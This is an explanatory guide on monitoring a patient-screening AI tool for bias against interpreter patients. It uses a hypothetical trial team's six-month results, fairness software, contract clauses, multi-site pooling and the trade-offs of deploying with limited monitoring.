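One radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that every AI project needs a champion "because the amount of work is unbelievable". The study recommends including that work in the champion's job plan. These estimates for the trial team are assumptions, and a team should replace them after timing its first month of work.

| Task | Assumed hours |
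|---|---|
| Export the outputs and calculate the gap | 1 |
| Read 48 rejected records at 10 minutes each | 8 |
| Meet for half an hour, three people | 1.5 |
| Update the log | 0.5 |
| **Total per month** | **11** |
| Each alert: read about 25 more records and look for a cause | 6 |
| Before launch: write the plan and get ethics approval | 20 |

Without the tool, Ana would read all 400 records, which would take 67 hours a month. With it, she reads about 120 selected records in 20 hours, which saves 47 hours. Monitoring uses about a quarter of the time saved. The silent run adds little work because Ana is still reading every record at that stage.

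### Six months of results

| Month | Others selected, of 340 | Interpreter patients selected, of 60 | Gap, in points | Interpreter patients' rejected records read | Eligible patients found in them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 103 | 17 | 2.0 | 24 of 43 | 1 | No action |
| February | 99 | 11 | 10.8, alert | All 49 | 1 | Keep using the tool |
| March | 104 | 18 | 0.6 | 24 of 42 | 0 | No action |
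| April | 102 | 10 | 13.3, alert | All 50 | 2 | Keep using the tool, ask about forms |
| May | 100 | 8 | 16.1, alert | All 52 | 4 | Pause for interpreter patients |
| June | 103 | 16 (silent run) | 3.6 | All 44 | 1 | Resume on July 1 |

February's alert was a false alarm. Ana found only one eligible patient among the 49 rejected, and Tom found no change in the tool or the records. Neither condition for a pause was met, so the team logged the alert and carried on.

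April's alert looked much the same, but this time the gap was real. On April 1 the hospital's interpreters had started using scanned forms, which the tool couldn't read. Ana found two missed patients, one fewer than the plan requires for a pause, and noticed that both had scanned forms. Tom asked the interpreting service about the forms and still had no answer at the end of May.

A second alert in a row came in May, so Ana paused the tool for interpreter patients that day. Ana then read May's rejected records and found four more missed patients, all with scanned forms. Of the seven eligible interpreter patients whom the tool had selected in April and May, only two had scanned forms. This pattern was better evidence of the cause than the number of missed patients, which was too small to prove much.

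The service went back to typed notes on June 1 and retyped the old forms. When Tom reran the tool on the 120 interpreter patients from April and May, it found 11 of the 13 who were eligible, up from 7. But those were the same records that had revealed the fault, so June's silent run on new patients was a fairer test. In that run, the gap was 3.6 points and the tool missed one eligible patient, so Ana ended the pause.

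Pausing after a single alert would have stopped the tool in April, but it would also have stopped it unnecessarily in February. Waiting until May did little harm because Ana had read every rejected record from both months and could still invite all six missed patients. Monitoring took about 90 hours over the six months.

### What this plan would miss

The plan would miss several kinds of bias:

- Gaps by age, sex, ethnicity or disability, because it compares only interpreter patients with everyone else.
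- A problem with one language, if the tool works well for the other interpreter patients.
- Small gaps. A true gap of 5 points would usually take more than a year to cause a pause.
- Selecting the wrong people at the right rate. If the tool selected 28% of interpreter patients but missed half of the eligible ones, there would usually be no alert. The samples would show it slowly, with about ten missed patients in six months instead of the usual four.
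- Missing information. If a diagnosis never reached the record, Ana would reject the patient too.
- Bias before or after screening, such as patients whom no clinic refers, or invitations that go out only in English.

The team could add a second comparison and change it every half-year, for example comparing by age in one and by sex in the next. This would take about an hour a month, and the team should treat the results as exploratory.

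### Free software

This team can calculate the monthly gap with one line in a spreadsheet, so it doesn't need special software. FairMon is a free program for monitoring a stream of decisions. It calculates how often an outcome occurs in each group, over all the data or a recent period, plots the results and marks where a gap passes a limit. It reads CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can save.

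*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitoring program on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and on moderation decisions by the Google Play Store in December 2025. In the Play Store data, software made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content, but its share for German often fell below 80% and rose to nearly 100% at weekends. These examples show that the program can process real data and display patterns, but not how often it raises false alarms. An alert means only that the observed gap passed the limit, which may happen by chance.

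The user has to write the comparison in a language called RTLola. New commands cut the COMPAS version from 30 lines to 13. Baumeister and colleagues say that people without monitoring expertise can now write such rules, but they report no test with users. Mistakes are easy to make even in one line. The paper gives a formula for the true positive rate, but the example code that follows it selects people who did not reoffend, so it compares false positive rates.

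FairMon can also pull a group's rate toward an expected value when the group has little data. This steadies the plot but can hide a real gap. If the trial team added 100 imaginary patients to each group every month, 30 of them selected, May's gap would shrink from 16.1 points to 5.8 and raise no alert.

*Fairboard* (2026) requires less skill. It is a free, browser-based dashboard, built for brain imaging, that accepts a table of results, runs statistical tests and produces a PDF report. A team should not upload patient data to the public website without approval, but the code is open, so a hospital's IT staff could install a private copy. *FairLogue* (2026) is a free toolkit that compares intersections of groups, but these would contain very few people at a site this size.

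Free tools can also stop receiving updates. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) listed 62 open-source fairness projects and classed each as active or inactive based on its latest activity. Before relying on a tool, a team can check its latest activity in a minute.

### Scheduled checks in commercial platforms

According to *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, no off-the-shelf tool can yet track performance continuously, split results by patient group and detect drift as it occurs. Most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Some commercial products do part of this. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which runs on a schedule, raises an alert when the margin of error around a result falls outside an allowed range, according to Narla.

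That rule limits false alarms but suits large groups better than small ones. May's gap of 16.1 points has a 95% range of about 6 to 26 points. If the trial team allowed gaps of up to 10 points, part of that range would be acceptable, so a rule that requires the whole range to be outside the limit would not raise an alert. It would not have raised one in any of the six months. Measuring over longer periods would help, but a team this small gains more from setting a low threshold and having a nurse read records.

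### Contract terms

US hospitals will soon lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, validation and performance. A federal rule ends this requirement on December 28, 2026. The government argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the information's actual readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams will have to ask for it in their contracts.

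The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) offers sample contract wording. Under it, the vendor must give 30 days' notice of updates, and the customer may delay or reject any that fail its tests. The vendor must also report any drop in performance beyond an agreed limit within 48 hours, and must revalidate the model, including a bias assessment, after every update and at least once a year. The customer may audit the vendor on 30 days' notice. For criminal justice agencies, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends requiring evidence of bias testing across demographic groups and a right to refuse updates that change the risk.

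But neither document requires results by group for the buyer's own patients or clients. The health guide's clause on drift suggests accuracy, precision and recall as measures, and all of them could stay steady overall while one group's results got worse. A team could add something like this:

> Every three months, and before each update, the vendor will report, for each group in Annex A, how many of the customer's patients the tool screened and how many it selected. Where outcomes are known, the vendor will also report how many true cases the tool selected and how many it missed.

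If the team asks for counts instead of percentages, it can calculate the margin of error and combine results from different periods. The vendor can provide results by group only if it has the group labels, so the team may prefer to ask for each patient's output and do the calculation itself.

*Making AI Safety Routine* (Bhagavathula and Williams, 2026) recommends that research organizations require performance monitoring during trials and a contractual right to audit the tools. This is advice, and the paper gives no evidence that vendors accept such terms or that gaps between groups shrink when they do. A three-person team has little bargaining power, although the trial's sponsor or the hospital may have more. If the team can get only one term, it should probably be the right to export every output, because without that it can't calculate even a selection rate.

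### Pooling data across sites

Suppose three other hospitals of the same size use the same tool. Each sends Tom four numbers a month, the counts of patients screened and selected in each group, so no patient records leave any site. With 240 interpreter patients a month across the four sites, the team could lower the alert threshold from 10 points to 7. A true gap of 2 points would then trigger an alert in about 6% of months, and a true gap of 10 points in about 85%. At one site with the 10-point threshold, the figures are about 10% and 50%.

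Adding up the counts from all sites can create a gap that doesn't exist at any of them. Suppose one hospital selects 40% of both groups and another selects 20% of both, because their patients differ. If the first has 20 interpreter patients and 300 others, and the second has 80 and 100, the combined rates are 24% for interpreter patients and 35% for the others. Tom should calculate the gap at each site and then average the gaps, giving more weight to sites with more interpreter patients.

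Pooling can also hide a problem at one hospital. If the scanned forms caused a 16-point gap at one of four equal sites and the others had gaps of 2 points, the average would be 5.5 points, below the threshold. Each site therefore needs to keep checking its own gap.

*Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* points out that medical societies in fields such as surgery and cardiology already run national registries to improve care. These registries are a precedent for sharing data, but they are not evidence that pooled monitoring reduces bias in AI.

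### Borrowed expertise

The trial team could probably manage with one day of a university statistician's time before launch, to check the thresholds, and an hour or two after a difficult alert. Some organizations are trying to make such help routine. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which hospitals and other organizations with AI expertise offer individual advice and monthly sessions on good practice to four community health centers and one community hospital in the US. An independent evaluation was under way, but its results were not yet available.

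The paper's best evidence comes from an earlier technology, electronic health records, which US regional centers helped small and rural practices adopt. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them at least partly, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that joined may already have been keener to adopt the records, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the centers. Adopting a system is also easier than noticing that it treats one group worse.

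A site with outside help still needs its own team. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each site have people responsible for project management, IT, analysis, clinical leadership and executive support, although some of them can come from outside. In the example, a statistician could have set better thresholds, but Ana was the one who noticed the scanned forms.

Regulators can also help, though usually less directly. For example, the UK data regulator has published a report on recruitment tools, which offers free advice to any organization.

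### Whether to deploy without adequate monitoring

One view is that a team that can't monitor a tool should not use it. Bhagavathula and Williams warn that organizations without trained staff may deploy systems they can't supervise responsibly. A weak check can also give false comfort. A participant in the NIST workshops raised this concern about organizations without enough expertise.

The opposing view, from Gulamali and colleagues, is that if regulators require local validation before offering help, low-resource sites will be unable to use AI at all, and the gap between rich and poor providers will widen. But this matters only if the tools help patients, and they note that the same kind of sepsis tool reduced deaths in one setting and was ineffective in another. They also want public money for monitoring, so they are not arguing for going without it. IHI takes the more practical view that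 current limits are no reason to abandon monitoring. At a minimum, it would require a fixed schedule, named measures and thresholds for reconsidering the tool.

A simple human check can reveal a lot. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a US Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Human reviewers then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the figure to 84%. These figures aren't broken down by group, but they exist only because people reviewed the cases and recorded the results.

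How much monitoring is enough depends on how many people a gap would harm before the team noticed, and how badly:

extra people missed = true cases per month in the group × gap in sensitivity × months until the team acts

For the trial team, a 10-point gap in sensitivity means two or three extra missed patients (6 × 0.10 × 4 = 2.4). They would lose a chance to join a trial but keep their ordinary care, and Ana would find some of them in time through her reading. A modest check is clearly better than none here, and probably good enough to justify using the tool.

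If the tool looked for strokes, the same calculation would give two or three extra missed strokes, and finding them at the end of the month would be too late. The radiologists interviewed also thought that critical uses such as stroke care needed much more frequent monitoring. But with only six cases a month, even daily checks would not detect a gap quickly. A team should rely on such a tool only if it has a safeguard for each patient, such as a doctor who reads every scan regardless of the tool's output.

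The trial team could also make limited use of the tool, by running it silently for longer or using it only to decide which records Ana reads first. If Ana still read all 400, the tool would save little time, but nobody would lose a place in the trial because the tool wrongly rejected them. Whatever the stakes, a team should let a tool reject people only if the team can see the outputs, review some of the rejections and switch the tool off.
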